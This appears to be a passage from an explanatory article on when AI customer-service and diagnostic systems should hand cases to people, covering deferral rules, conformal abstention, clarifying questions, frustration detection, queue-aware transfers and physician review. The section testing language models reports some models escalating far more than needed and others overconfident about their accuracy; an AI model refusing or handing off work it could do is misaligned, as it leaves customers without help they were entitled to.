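Here r is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it answers. The error e₁ is 1 if the system's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and e₂ is defined the same way for the person's answer. The loss is lowest if the system hands over whenever the person is at least as likely as the system to be right on that case. With the shop's costs included, the system should hand over when q − p exceeds c/w, where p and q are now the values for the individual case. If q is the same for every case, this is again a fixed threshold on p, so Chow's rule is a special case of learning to defer.

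In this example, staff are right 90% of the time overall, so the shop uses the 65% threshold. But they often get discount codes wrong because they can't see the rules of each promotion.

| | Discount codes | Warranty |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | 60% | 70% |
| Staff are right | 50% | 98% |
| Average cost if the system answers | 8 | 6 |
| Average cost if staff answer | 15 | 5.40 |
| Action with a 65% threshold | hand over | answer |
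| Cheaper action | answer | hand over |

The threshold hands over the kind of question the system should answer, and has the system answer the kind it should hand over. On 100 questions of each kind, this leads to 80 wrong answers and a cost of 2,100. Comparing the system with staff on each kind leads to 42 wrong answers and a cost of 1,340, with the same number of handovers. The system's confidence is perfectly calibrated in this example, so better calibration wouldn't help.

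Mozannar and Sontag identify another weakness of separate confidence scores, in how the model learns. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the person classifies the larger one perfectly. The model can only separate classes with a straight line. If it trains on everything, its line is a compromise that probably separates neither group well. If its training takes the person into account, it can leave the larger group to the person and fit its line to the smaller one. No threshold applied afterwards can recover this gain, because the model trained on everything never learned to handle the smaller group.

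Their solution treats "hand over" as one more possible answer. The model divides 100% among all the answers, including this one, and its training loss for each case is

−ln s − b · ln h

where s is the share it gives to the correct answer, h is the share it gives to "hand over", and b is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. After ideal training, the best answer gets a share of p/(1 + q) and "hand over" gets q/(1 + q). For the discount codes these are 40% and 33%, so the model answers. For the warranty they are 35% and 49%, so it hands over. This version leaves out the cost of staff time, but Mozannar and Sontag show that it is easy to add.

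Both papers studied models that choose from a fixed list of labels, such as those for chest X-rays or offensive posts. A shop that rents a commercial language model usually can't train it this way. But if the shop has a record of how staff answered, it can still estimate their accuracy for each kind of question and compare it with the system's.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, apply the same idea to current language models without retraining them. They estimate the probability that help would materially improve the model's output, and the model asks for help when this estimate is above a threshold, which adjusts as results come in. Since the software gets feedback on whether help was useful only when it asks, it also asks at random in a small share of the other cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks, including medical diagnosis and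 mathematics, this method asked for help far less often than the model did when it decided for itself, and missed about as many or fewer cases where help would have mattered. When answers can be checked, the method counts help as useful if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, but doesn't penalise help that turns a right answer into a wrong one. That could be a problem with the discount codes, where staff would spoil some correct answers.

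### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A shop may not know what a wrong answer costs but still know how many it can tolerate. Conformal abstention uses a held-out set of past questions with known answers to set a confidence threshold for that target. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) developed the method for language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. They tested it with Google's Gemini Pro, using agreement among the model's sampled answers as the confidence score.

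The system first answers all n held-out questions. For each candidate threshold, the shop counts k, the number of wrong answers with confidence at or above it. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 199 past questions and a target of 5%, k can be at most 9. The shop therefore lowers the threshold until one more step would let a tenth wrong answer through. The probability of a wrong answer to the next question is then at most 5%. This is an average over all the held-out sets the shop might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too low.

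The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. If the system answers only half of them, up to 10% of the answers customers receive could be wrong. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, instead limit the error rate among the answers given. For each threshold, they calculate an upper bound that the true error rate exceeds only with a small probability, and they accept the threshold if the bound is within the target. Suppose 8 of 200 answers above a threshold are wrong, which is 4%. A simple bound with 95% certainty adds √(ln 20 / 400), or almost 9 points, and gives about 13%. An exact calculation gives about 7%. Both bounds exceed the 5% target, even though the measured rate is below it.

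Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. The table shows results for four of them on TriviaQA with the exact bound. The researchers randomly split the questions into a held-out half and a test half 100 times. The last column counts the splits in which no threshold met the 5% target.

| Model | Errors if it answers everything | Answered, 10% target | Answered, 5% target | No threshold, 5% target |
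|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 99.9% | 62% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 94% | 72% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 52% | 24% | 34 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 57% | 30% | 99 |

The method uses the scores only to rank answers, so it needs discrimination but not calibration. Llama made more errors overall than the larger Qwen model but could answer more questions at the 5% target, so its scores must have separated its mistakes from its correct answers better. At the 10% target, the average error rate on the test questions stayed below 10% for all seven models. However, the experiments used every score in the data as a candidate threshold, while the proof requires the candidates to be fixed in advance. The results are therefore good evidence that the method works, but the formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

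The guarantee also assumes that the held-out questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. This fails if customers start asking about something else. If a shop launches a complicated loyalty scheme after setting its threshold, for example, the system may be wrong more often at every level of confidence. A change in the mix of familiar questions also breaks the assumption. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shifted the mix towards harder questions, and a single threshold then exceeded its error limit in 31% to 39% of trials. Separate thresholds for groups of questions kept errors at or near the limit, but they can leave far fewer questions answered. In one comparison, setting thresholds by both subject and difficulty reduced the share answered from 85% to 48%.

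The shop can also break the guarantee by changing its own system. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that new settings for running a model break it even if the questions stay the same. After any such change, the shop has to set the threshold again with fresh answers.

Setting the threshold is also harder for conversations because messages within one conversation depend on each other. If the system misunderstands a customer at the start, several of its replies may be wrong for the same reason. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) therefore treats each whole dialogue as one item when setting the threshold. A log of 200 conversations with ten replies each counts as 200 items rather than 2,000. A threshold set on first answers may also be too low for later ones, because models tend to become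 more overconfident after pushback.

### When a clarifying question is worth its cost

The rules so far offer only two actions, but the system can also ask the customer a question. *Value of Information* (2026) defines the value of a question as the expected benefit of acting after the reply, minus the expected benefit of acting now. The system should ask only if this value outweighs the burden of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

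Suppose the delivery-fee customer is equally likely to mean the standard order or the express one. The system is 95% sure that the fee is refundable on the standard order and 35% sure that it is on the express order. These two figures average to the 65% it started with. Staff are again always right, and the costs are still 5 and 20.

| What the system knows | Confidence in its best answer | Cheapest action | Average cost |
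|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 65% (refundable) | hand over | 5 |
| Customer means the standard order | 95% (refundable) | answer | 1 |
| Customer means the express order | 65% (not refundable) | hand over | 5 |

After the question, the average cost is (1 + 5)/2 = 3. The question lowers the average cost by 2, so the system should ask it when the delay and annoyance to the customer add less than 2. The question helps because one of the two replies would change what the system does. If both orders had express delivery, the system would hand over regardless of the reply, and the question would save nothing.

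*Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide in much the same way, asking a question when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could do with full information. No question can be worth more than this loss. In the example, full information would save 5, but asking which order the customer means would save only 2, because the terms would still not mention express delivery.

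A real system has to estimate these quantities. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does this with a language model, which suggests what the user might mean, drafts five possible questions and predicts how the user would respond. The system asks the best question if its value, minus a penalty for length, is higher than the value of acting at once. Messages within a word limit have no penalty. Beyond the limit, the penalty rises until a message is twice that long. The decision depends on how well the suggested meanings cover what the user might mean. If they leave out the express order, the system will have no reason to ask.

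Asking may also have a drawback that these formulas leave out. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people did everyday tasks, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment, with an assistant that either answered directly or asked two questions first. Those who got questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke one of the stated requirements. A clarifying question may therefore make a customer miss a mistake they would otherwise have caught, which raises the expected cost of answering. In the example, that would reduce the saving of 2.

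### Do language models follow the rule?

A shop could also let the language model decide when to hand over. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight models do this, a larger and a smaller one from each of four families. They used four tasks based on records of real decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. They ran a separate check on moral dilemmas. None of the tasks was a customer conversation, and each had only two possible answers.

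The model first made a prediction and explained it in one sentence. In a second message, the researchers asked it to choose between acting on the prediction and escalating to a human. In most conditions, the prompt also contained an accuracy signal, such as a statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. This let the researchers see how the model's escalation rate changed with the stated accuracy. They used 250 scenarios per condition, or 50 when the model reasoned at length.

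They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column of the table shows how many times worse than a handover an error would have to be to justify that threshold, calculated by applying the cost rule in reverse.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in handovers |
|---|---|---|
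| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no cost is high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no cost is high enough |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. The figures are rough, because several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose. But the thresholds differ widely, even within a model family. A shop that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see far fewer handovers without changing its instructions. The prompts in this part of the study didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. For the shop's costs, though, the right threshold would be 75%, and no model was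 within five points of it.

The researchers then removed the accuracy signal. To infer each model's implied estimate of its own accuracy, they found the stated accuracy that had previously produced the same escalation rate. Of 304 combinations of model and condition, 201 (66%) showed overconfidence. The average estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while the models' actual average accuracies were between 75% and 80%. Overconfidence didn't always mean too few handovers. Mixtral had the highest average estimate but also one of the highest thresholds, so it still escalated often.

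Next, the researchers told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, the same ratio as in the shop. They also put the accuracy signal back in the prompt. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when accuracy was below 75% or acted when it was above 75%.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
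| Costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and extra reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason at length. For GPT-5-mini, stating the costs added 11 points by itself, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't allow users to switch off the model's reasoning completely. Extra reasoning without the costs made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated less, so its decisions were no better overall. In the penalty experiments of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's abstention rate hardly changed with the cost of an error. One difference is that those prompts didn't state how accurate the model was likely to be.

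DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations that took the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. With an accuracy of 91% and a ratio of 4, for example, the result is 9% × 4 = 0.36, so the model should act. The training covered three of the tasks and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The model then made the right decision in every test but one, including those on the film task, which it hadn't trained on. In the test it got wrong, both actions had the same cost.

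This result depended on telling the model the accuracy. When the researchers withheld it, correct decisions fell to about 84% on the two tasks they report, hotel bookings and loans. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and its guesses were too high. The 84% overstates how well the model did, because it averages over six cost ratios and a rough guess is good enough for the extreme ones. If an error costs 50 times as much as a handover, the threshold is 98%, and any guess between 75% and 85% leads to a handover. At a cost ratio of 4, where the accuracy matters most, the model made the right decision only 48% to 68% of the time.

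The training had taught the model to apply the cost rule, which ordinary software can do in one line of code, but not to judge how likely it was to be right. Customers' messages don't state how accurate the system is on their questions, so the shop would have to supply that figure, for example from a probe, repeated samples or the system's past accuracy on similar questions.

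## Detecting a failing conversation and transferring it to a person

A confidence estimate applies to one answer, and a conversation can fail even if every answer in it is correct. Suppose a customer asks the shop to send a parcel to her office instead of her home. The system explains, with 90% confidence, how to change the address on her account. She replies, "No, just this parcel," and gets the same explanation with the same confidence. The explanation is accurate and the confidence is high, so a confidence threshold wouldn't trigger a handover. But the repeated reply suggests that a third attempt will fail too.

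Software can look for several signals of this kind: repetition by either side, misheard speech on the phone, frustration, and requests for a person.

### Signs of frustration

Few frustrated users swear at the system or insult it. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) examined 555 real conversations with an automated assistant that books appointments and directs people to the right department. Three annotators judged about a third of the users to be frustrated. The company's own detector searched each message for profanity, insults and words for negative emotions. It raised no false alarms but found only 1% of the frustrated users.

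The users wrote or spoke about three words at a time, and their frustration showed mostly in context and repetition. In one example, a user could only come after 6 p.m. because of work, but the system just offered the next free slot. Such exchanges contain no negative wording. The table compares the keyword detector with some alternatives.

| Method | Frustrated users it found | Flagged users who were frustrated |
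|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 1% | 100% |
| Sentiment model, last message only | 58% | 51% |
| Sentiment model, whole conversation | 92% | 34% |
| Classifier using features of the dialogue | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 96% | 74% |

The sentiment model did no better than random flagging when it read the whole conversation, since about a third of all users were frustrated anyway. It did poorly partly because it counted the system's own apologies as negative. GPT-4o received only the conversation and a description of frustration. Its overall score, an average over frustrated and calm users, rose from 67% with the last message to 86% with the whole conversation.

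All the methods struggled with long negotiations, where a customer who rejects four time slots may still accept a fifth. The annotators agreed only moderately (0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some apparent errors are matters of opinion.

A system can also count signs that a conversation is failing. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) counts its clarifying questions and the customer's requests for a person. Other signals can prompt it to consider a handover, but it decides by applying fixed rules to these counts. The counts reset when the topic changes, so two failed attempts at a refund don't affect a new question about opening hours.

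### Predicting failure from the first two exchanges

Work on predicting failure from logged conversations began with telephone systems. Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues (2002), in *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System*, used 4,692 calls to AT&T's "How May I Help You?" system. The system answered calls from real customers and identified which of 14 services they wanted, such as a collect call or credit for a wrong number. A human agent monitored each call and could take over.

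About a third of the calls were problematic, meaning that the caller hung up, the agent took over or the system carried out the wrong task. These labels are imperfect. As Walker and colleagues point out, a caller may hang up because a child has started crying, and some agents step in sooner than others.

For each exchange, the logs recorded details such as the length of the caller's speech, the recognised words, the system's confidence in each possible task and whether it had repeated a question. A learning program used these details to produce if-then rules. One rule predicted failure if the caller's second utterance lasted more than three seconds, the system took it for a request to dial a number, and the system had probably misunderstood it.

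Always predicting success would have been right for 67.1% of the 867 test calls. The rules reached at most 70.1% accuracy after one exchange but 80.3% after two. They reached 87% when given the whole call, but by then it was too late to transfer the caller. The next table breaks down the predictions of a version with 79.2% accuracy after two exchanges.

| What happened | Share of calls | Predicted to fail |
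|---|---|---|
| System completed the right task | 67% | 6% |
| System completed the wrong task | 12% | 31% |
| Agent took over | 12% | 59% |
| Caller hung up | 8% | 64% |

The rules found about half of the problematic calls, and four in five of their warnings were correct. They did worst when the system completed the wrong task. In one such call, a caller wanted to know the amount of a bill, but the system asked for a phone number to charge. The caller kept giving digits until the system thanked them, and nothing in the system's records marked the call as a failure.

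Walker and colleagues then retrained the predictor on equal numbers of successful and wrong-task calls. It now detected 79% of the wrong-task calls, which they take as a sign that these calls aren't inherently harder to predict. But it also flagged 39% of the successful ones. Much of the gain may therefore have come from predicting failure more often, which would send staff many calls that the system could have handled.

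They argue that the system should base a transfer on a prediction of how the whole call will end, rather than on a single misunderstanding, because it can often recover from one. When measuring accuracy, they treat a needless transfer and a failed call as equally bad, although they note that the first takes up staff time and the second may lose the company a customer.

### Weighing a likely failure against the queue

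A caller whose conversation is likely to fail may still be better off staying with the system if the wait for an operator is long. *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004) combines predictions of failure with a model of the operators' queue to decide when a transfer is worthwhile.

Microsoft's *Queue-theoretic models for ideal integration of automated call routing systems*, a patent on the same method, describes the data, which came from VoiceDialer, a telephone directory that tried to recognise which of more than 20,000 names a caller had said. Over 11 months, it logged nearly 60,000 calls and found the right name in 45% of them. In about a third of the calls, people hung up or pressed a key for the operator without trying to say a name, and a growing share asked for the operator at once. Among callers who did try,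 the success rate was 69%.

After each attempt, the speech recogniser produced a list of possible names with confidence scores. The researchers built a separate failure model for each stage of the call, from one attempt to four. At every stage, the most informative feature described the shape of the latest list. After the second attempt, for example, it was the largest gap between neighbouring scores. A large gap can mean that one name stands out from the rest.

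| Attempts so far | Accuracy of the baseline | Accuracy of the failure model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7% | 75.9% |
| 2 | 61.8% | 75.1% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 61.8% | 82.3% |

The gain of 23 points after three attempts slightly overstates the improvement. The baseline is right 48.3% of the time, but with only two outcomes, reversing every guess would make it right 51.7% of the time. A fairer figure for the gain is therefore about 20 points.

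Two more predictions go into the decision: how long the call will take to succeed or fail, and how long the caller would wait for an operator. A simplified version shows how they fit together. Let f be the chance that the system fails, D the average time the caller would still spend with it, W the wait for an operator, and h the cost of the operator's time, expressed in minutes of the caller's time. If every failed call goes to an operator in the end, then

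cost of transferring now = W + h

cost of continuing = D + f(W + h)

Transferring the caller is better when (1 − f)(W + h) < D, where 1 − f is the chance that the caller wouldn't have needed an operator, W + h is the cost of an operator, and D is the time the caller would spend on further attempts.

If ten operators take calls lasting three minutes on average and calls arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about one second with 100 calls an hour. With 190 calls an hour, the operators are busy 95% of the time and the average wait is about five minutes. In both cases the system has a 60% chance of failing, the caller would spend another minute with it, and the operator's time is valued at the equivalent of two minutes.

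| | Wait for an operator | Cost of transferring now | Cost of continuing | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hour | 1 second | 2.0 minutes | 2.2 minutes | transfer |
| Busy hour | 5 minutes | 7.0 minutes | 5.2 minutes | continue |

With these numbers, a transfer is justified only when the risk of failure exceeds 50% in the quiet hour or 86% in the busy hour. The calculation assumes that a minute with a failing system is no worse than a minute on hold, and it ignores callers who give up. A shop that expects to lose customers through failed attempts should count that loss against continuing, which would lower both thresholds.

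Paek and Horvitz evaluated the procedure by working out how it would have performed on logged calls. This test can't show how callers would have reacted to being transferred earlier or kept longer.

### Transfers that delay other customers

The calculation above counts only the wait of the caller who might be transferred. When operators are busy, transferring that caller also delays everyone who joins the queue afterwards.

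Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, include this delay in the decision. They study platforms where software removes harmful posts and sends some to human reviewers. Reviewers are scarce relative to the volume of posts. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Platforms typically use two fixed thresholds and send the posts between them to review. This creates a long queue when many posts arrive at once, and when few arrive, reviewers sit idle while the software makes mistakes on posts just outside the thresholds.

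In Lykouris and Weng's method, the software estimates the expected harm from deciding on a post without human review. It sends the post to review only if a weighted version of this harm exceeds the harm from delaying other posts' reviews, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that the method's average loss grows only with the square root of the longest time a post stays in view, while the loss from relying entirely on software or entirely on reviewers grows in direct proportion to that time.

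A post can do harm while it waits for review, but a customer in a queue is mainly losing time. The model by Saketos and colleagues is closer to a help desk. It charges a fixed cost for each handover, a cost for each wrong answer and a further cost for every round that a case waits. The system should hand over when

1 − p > M/w

where p and w are again the chance of a right answer and the cost of a wrong one, and M is the full cost of a handover, including the extra waiting it causes. Without waiting costs, this is the ordinary threshold rule.

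For example, nobody else will join the queue after the last customer of the day. As before, a handover costs the shop 5 and a wrong answer costs it 20. Each round of waiting costs 0.5 per case, and staff have a 50% chance of finishing a case in each round. If b cases are already waiting, Saketos and colleagues' formula for clearing a queue gives M = 5 + 0.5(2b + 1).

| Cases already waiting | Full cost of a handover | Threshold |
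|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 72.5% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 47.5% |
| 10 | 15.5 | 22.5% |

With ten cases waiting, the system should give an answer even if it has only a 25% chance of being right. That minimises the total cost, but it is bad for the customer who gets the answer. If the shop can also abstain and reply by email the next day, it should compare that option too.

The system also has to learn how accurate its answers are at each level of confidence, and it can learn this only from cases that an expert reviews. If it overestimates its accuracy at some level, it stops handing over those cases and gets no reviews that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate and raises it as reviews come in. They tested it with Qwen models on mathematics and medical exam questions. Taking the queue into account brought no benefit when experts finished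 each case before the next arrived, but it helped a great deal when they were slower. Their model of the problem assumes that experts are always right and that each case is a single question. For a conversation, p would have to be the chance that the system eventually resolves the customer's problem, which is what Walker and colleagues tried to predict.

### Labelling every message

Later researchers tried to find the exact message in a text chat at which a person should step in. For their 2020 handover detector, Liu and colleagues had experts label every message in 7,500 chats from the shopping site Taobao as "normal" or "transferable". A message was transferable if the customer asked for a person, received an unsatisfactory answer or expressed a negative emotion. Experts could also label a message transferable when either side repeated itself.

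One model estimates each message's difficulty from features such as its length and rare words, scores its emotion, and compares it with earlier messages to detect repetition. It combines these results with the preceding conversation to estimate the probability that the conversation should be transferred to a person at that message.

In one example, a customer kept asking how a "buy two, get one free" offer worked, and the chatbot replied with a long text about various promotions. The model flagged that reply. The customer then wrote that they didn't understand how to place an order, and three messages later asked whether any human was there. The strongest rival model on one of the two sets of chats did not flag a problem until two messages before that request.

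The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most transferable messages and raises few false alarms. Their model scored 67% on chats about clothing and 69% on chats about make-up, while the best earlier method scored 62% on both. Removing the comparison between messages lowered both scores to 64%. Removing the emotion score lowered them less, by about one point on clothing and four on make-up, so repetition was the more useful signal. The researchers also devised a timing score that gives partial credit for near misses.

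More than 90% of these chats contained at least one transferable message, so they can't show how often the model would interrupt conversations that were going well. In *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2021) used another 13,540 Taobao chats, in which only about 7% of the messages were transferable. Customers had rated these chats on three levels of satisfaction.

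Their model learns to predict transferable messages and the final rating together, so that each task can inform the other. A chatbot's reply may be a reason to transfer, but only the customer's messages count as direct evidence of satisfaction. The model also gives more weight to trouble near the end of a chat when it predicts the rating.

| | Clothing | Make-up |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for transferable messages, 2020 model | 66.7% | 61.1% |
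| F1 for transferable messages, joint model | 69.2% | 65.9% |
| Accuracy on ratings, best earlier model | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy on ratings, joint model | 79.5% | 80.8% |

When the researchers stopped the two tasks from exchanging information, the F1 score fell by about four points on both sets. They also found that chats with transferable messages towards the end tended to get lower ratings. The labels mark where experts thought a transfer was needed, so this pattern may mean only that unresolved trouble leaves customers dissatisfied. To test whether the shop should transfer customers earlier, an experiment would have to vary the time of the actual transfer.

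### A triage agent for bank customers

Current language models can do much of this work from written instructions, without training on thousands of labelled chats. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the British bank NatWest. When a customer reports a suspicious payment, one agent asks questions and classifies the case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive, which determines which team handles it. A second agent watches for reasons to end the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop.

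The bank had no labelled chats to test the agent on, so the researchers used language models to simulate customers, based on transcripts of past phone calls and transaction records. On about 3,000 of these synthetic cases, the agent's classification accuracy was 30.6% higher than that of the bank's older phone menu with GPT-5, and between 20.0% and 28.4% higher with four earlier models. When the bank's own experts played the customers, the average gain was 16.0%.

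The smaller figure is probably the better guide to real use, though the experts weren't distressed customers either. A simulated customer draws on a transcript, so it may give the relevant facts more readily than someone who has just lost money. The two figures may also differ because the expert tests ran over several rounds while the developers were still improving the agent.

The agent that detects handovers had precision and recall above 90%, meaning that over 90% of the handovers it detected were warranted and it missed fewer than 10% of those needed. Atreya and colleagues measured this with a set of trigger phrases, so the result shows that the agent recognises customers who use the expected words. It is little evidence of how the agent would perform with customers like those in Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' data, who were frustrated but almost never used those words.

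Automated scoring doesn't fill that gap yet. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the conversations and compared its yes-or-no ratings with the experts'. The ratings agreed 79% to 92% of the time on things like factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. Atreya and colleagues suggest that people may need to check emotionally difficult cases.

### What the person receives

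Detecting a failing conversation helps the customer only if the transfer reaches someone. *SCOPE* (2026), which presents a way to turn written policies into checkable programs, defines escalation strictly. A reply counts if it transfers the customer to a live person, opens a ticket for a human specialist, tells the customer that a person will make contact, or links directly to a live chat with a person. Giving out a phone number, an email address or a link to a general help page doesn't count, because the customer still has to start again. Some of the NatWest agent's handovers might not qualify, since it can direct customers to a specialist team's phone line.

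The employee who takes over also needs to know what has happened. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends a readable summary of the conversation, the customer's details and every action the system has tried, so that customers don't have to repeat themselves. It also advises telling the customer that they are being transferred and why. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* has a similar list for people handing over work at the end of a shift, which covers the current status, the next action, any obstacles and the policies that apply. The recipient has to accept the work before the software reassigns it, so a case can't end up with someone who doesn't know about it.

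For the customer who wanted her parcel sent to the office, the summary might look like this:

| Item | What the employee reads |
|---|---|
| Request | Send this parcel to the customer's office. Keep the home address on her account. |
| Status | The parcel is still in the warehouse. |
| Already tried | The system explained twice how to change the account address. |
| Obstacle | The system can't change the address on an existing order. |
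| Next action | Change the delivery address before the 4 p.m. collection. |
| Policy | Confirm the customer's identity first. |

The third line matters most here. Without it, the employee may well begin by explaining how to change the account address.

These lists are design advice, and the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues found that repeating an unmet request was a common sign of user frustration. Walker and colleagues cite earlier research in which callers disliked being asked the same thing again and over-enunciated when they repeated themselves, which made speech recognition worse. Both findings concern repeating oneself to a machine. Customers may be more patient with a person, or less patient because they have already explained everything once. A shop could test the effect of the summary by giving it to employees in a random half of transfers and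 comparing the length and outcome of the calls.

A summary can also be wrong. The NatWest experts checked whether the agent's closing summary was faithful to the conversation, and the share of favourable ratings was above a threshold of 75% to 80%. A fair number of summaries could still be poor, so the employee should also have the full conversation.

Operators lose time when a call reaches them without context, and this matters most when the queue is long. In the busy hour from the earlier example, ten operators handle 190 three-minute calls. If they need another 30 seconds per call to ask what the customer has already told the system, the calls require about 11 operators, and the queue grows until the rush ends. If a good summary instead saves 15 seconds per call, the average wait falls from about five minutes to 75 seconds.

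## Handovers required whatever the confidence

Some cases have to go to a person even if the system is almost certain of its answer. A shop's system may be 99% sure that the shop owes a customer a refund, but if only an employee may approve refunds, the system still has to pass the case on. Better confidence estimates wouldn't change that, because the system would still lack the authority to approve the refund.

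Very high stakes can have the same effect. Suppose a handover costs 5 and a wrong answer to a certain kind of question costs 2,000. Under the cost rule, the system should answer only above 99.75% confidence. To establish with 95% certainty that the system's error rate on these questions is below 0.25%, the shop would need about 1,200 answers in a row without a mistake. It will seldom have that many answers to a rare and dangerous kind of question, so it is simpler to send every such question to a person. In other cases, the law requires a handover.

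### A doctor behind every diagnosis

In medicine, the stakes are high and only licensed professionals may give patients individual diagnoses and treatment plans. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE, Google's conversational system for diagnosis, built around this rule. This version, g-AMIE (the "g" stands for "guardrailed"), interviews the patient but leaves all individual advice to a supervising physician.

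One program in g-AMIE takes the patient's history, lists possible diagnoses and asks questions that help tell them apart. It stops asking when its confidence in a diagnosis is high or it reaches a turn limit, and a physician reviews the case either way. A separate program checks every reply for individual advice and rewrites the reply if necessary. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it couldn't provide a diagnosis. After the interview, the system drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. The physician can read both beside the full transcript, edit them, and either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

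The researchers tested this in text consultations, with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two human groups also had to withhold advice. More experienced physicians supervised all three groups without knowing which group had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

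| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct condition ranked first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Supervisor approved the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The first row depends on a fuzzy definition of advice. Raters found no consultation in which g-AMIE had definitely given advice, so the remaining 10% were borderline cases, such as a suggestion to keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. The comparison also favours g-AMIE, because physicians normally give advice during a consultation and nobody had trained the human groups to withhold it or to work by text chat.

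The supervisors' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses more appropriate in about 7% of scenarios and less appropriate in 22%. But the supervisors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and they often added a recommendation for more urgent care. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that supervisors and raters sometimes had different purposes for the notes. Still, the results support mandatory review more for keeping a licensed person accountable than for improving the diagnosis.

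Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time physicians needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. The system closes no cases by itself, so its coverage is zero, but it saves around 40% of the physician's time. The saving might be smaller in practice, since supervisors found the work demanding and wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

Other health services involve clinicians at different points. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, the health company Alan's chat agent, which excludes high-risk conversations. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can take over the chat. ASHABot, which supports community health workers in India, passes a question to nurse-midwives only when it can't answer. This takes less of the clinicians' time than reviewing every reply, but it works only if the system can detect which questions it can't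 answer.

### When a user mentions suicide

NPR (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. ChatGPT shows them local helplines and may encourage them to contact emergency services or someone they trust. Since May 2026, an optional feature has also let ChatGPT alert a person the user has chosen in advance (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

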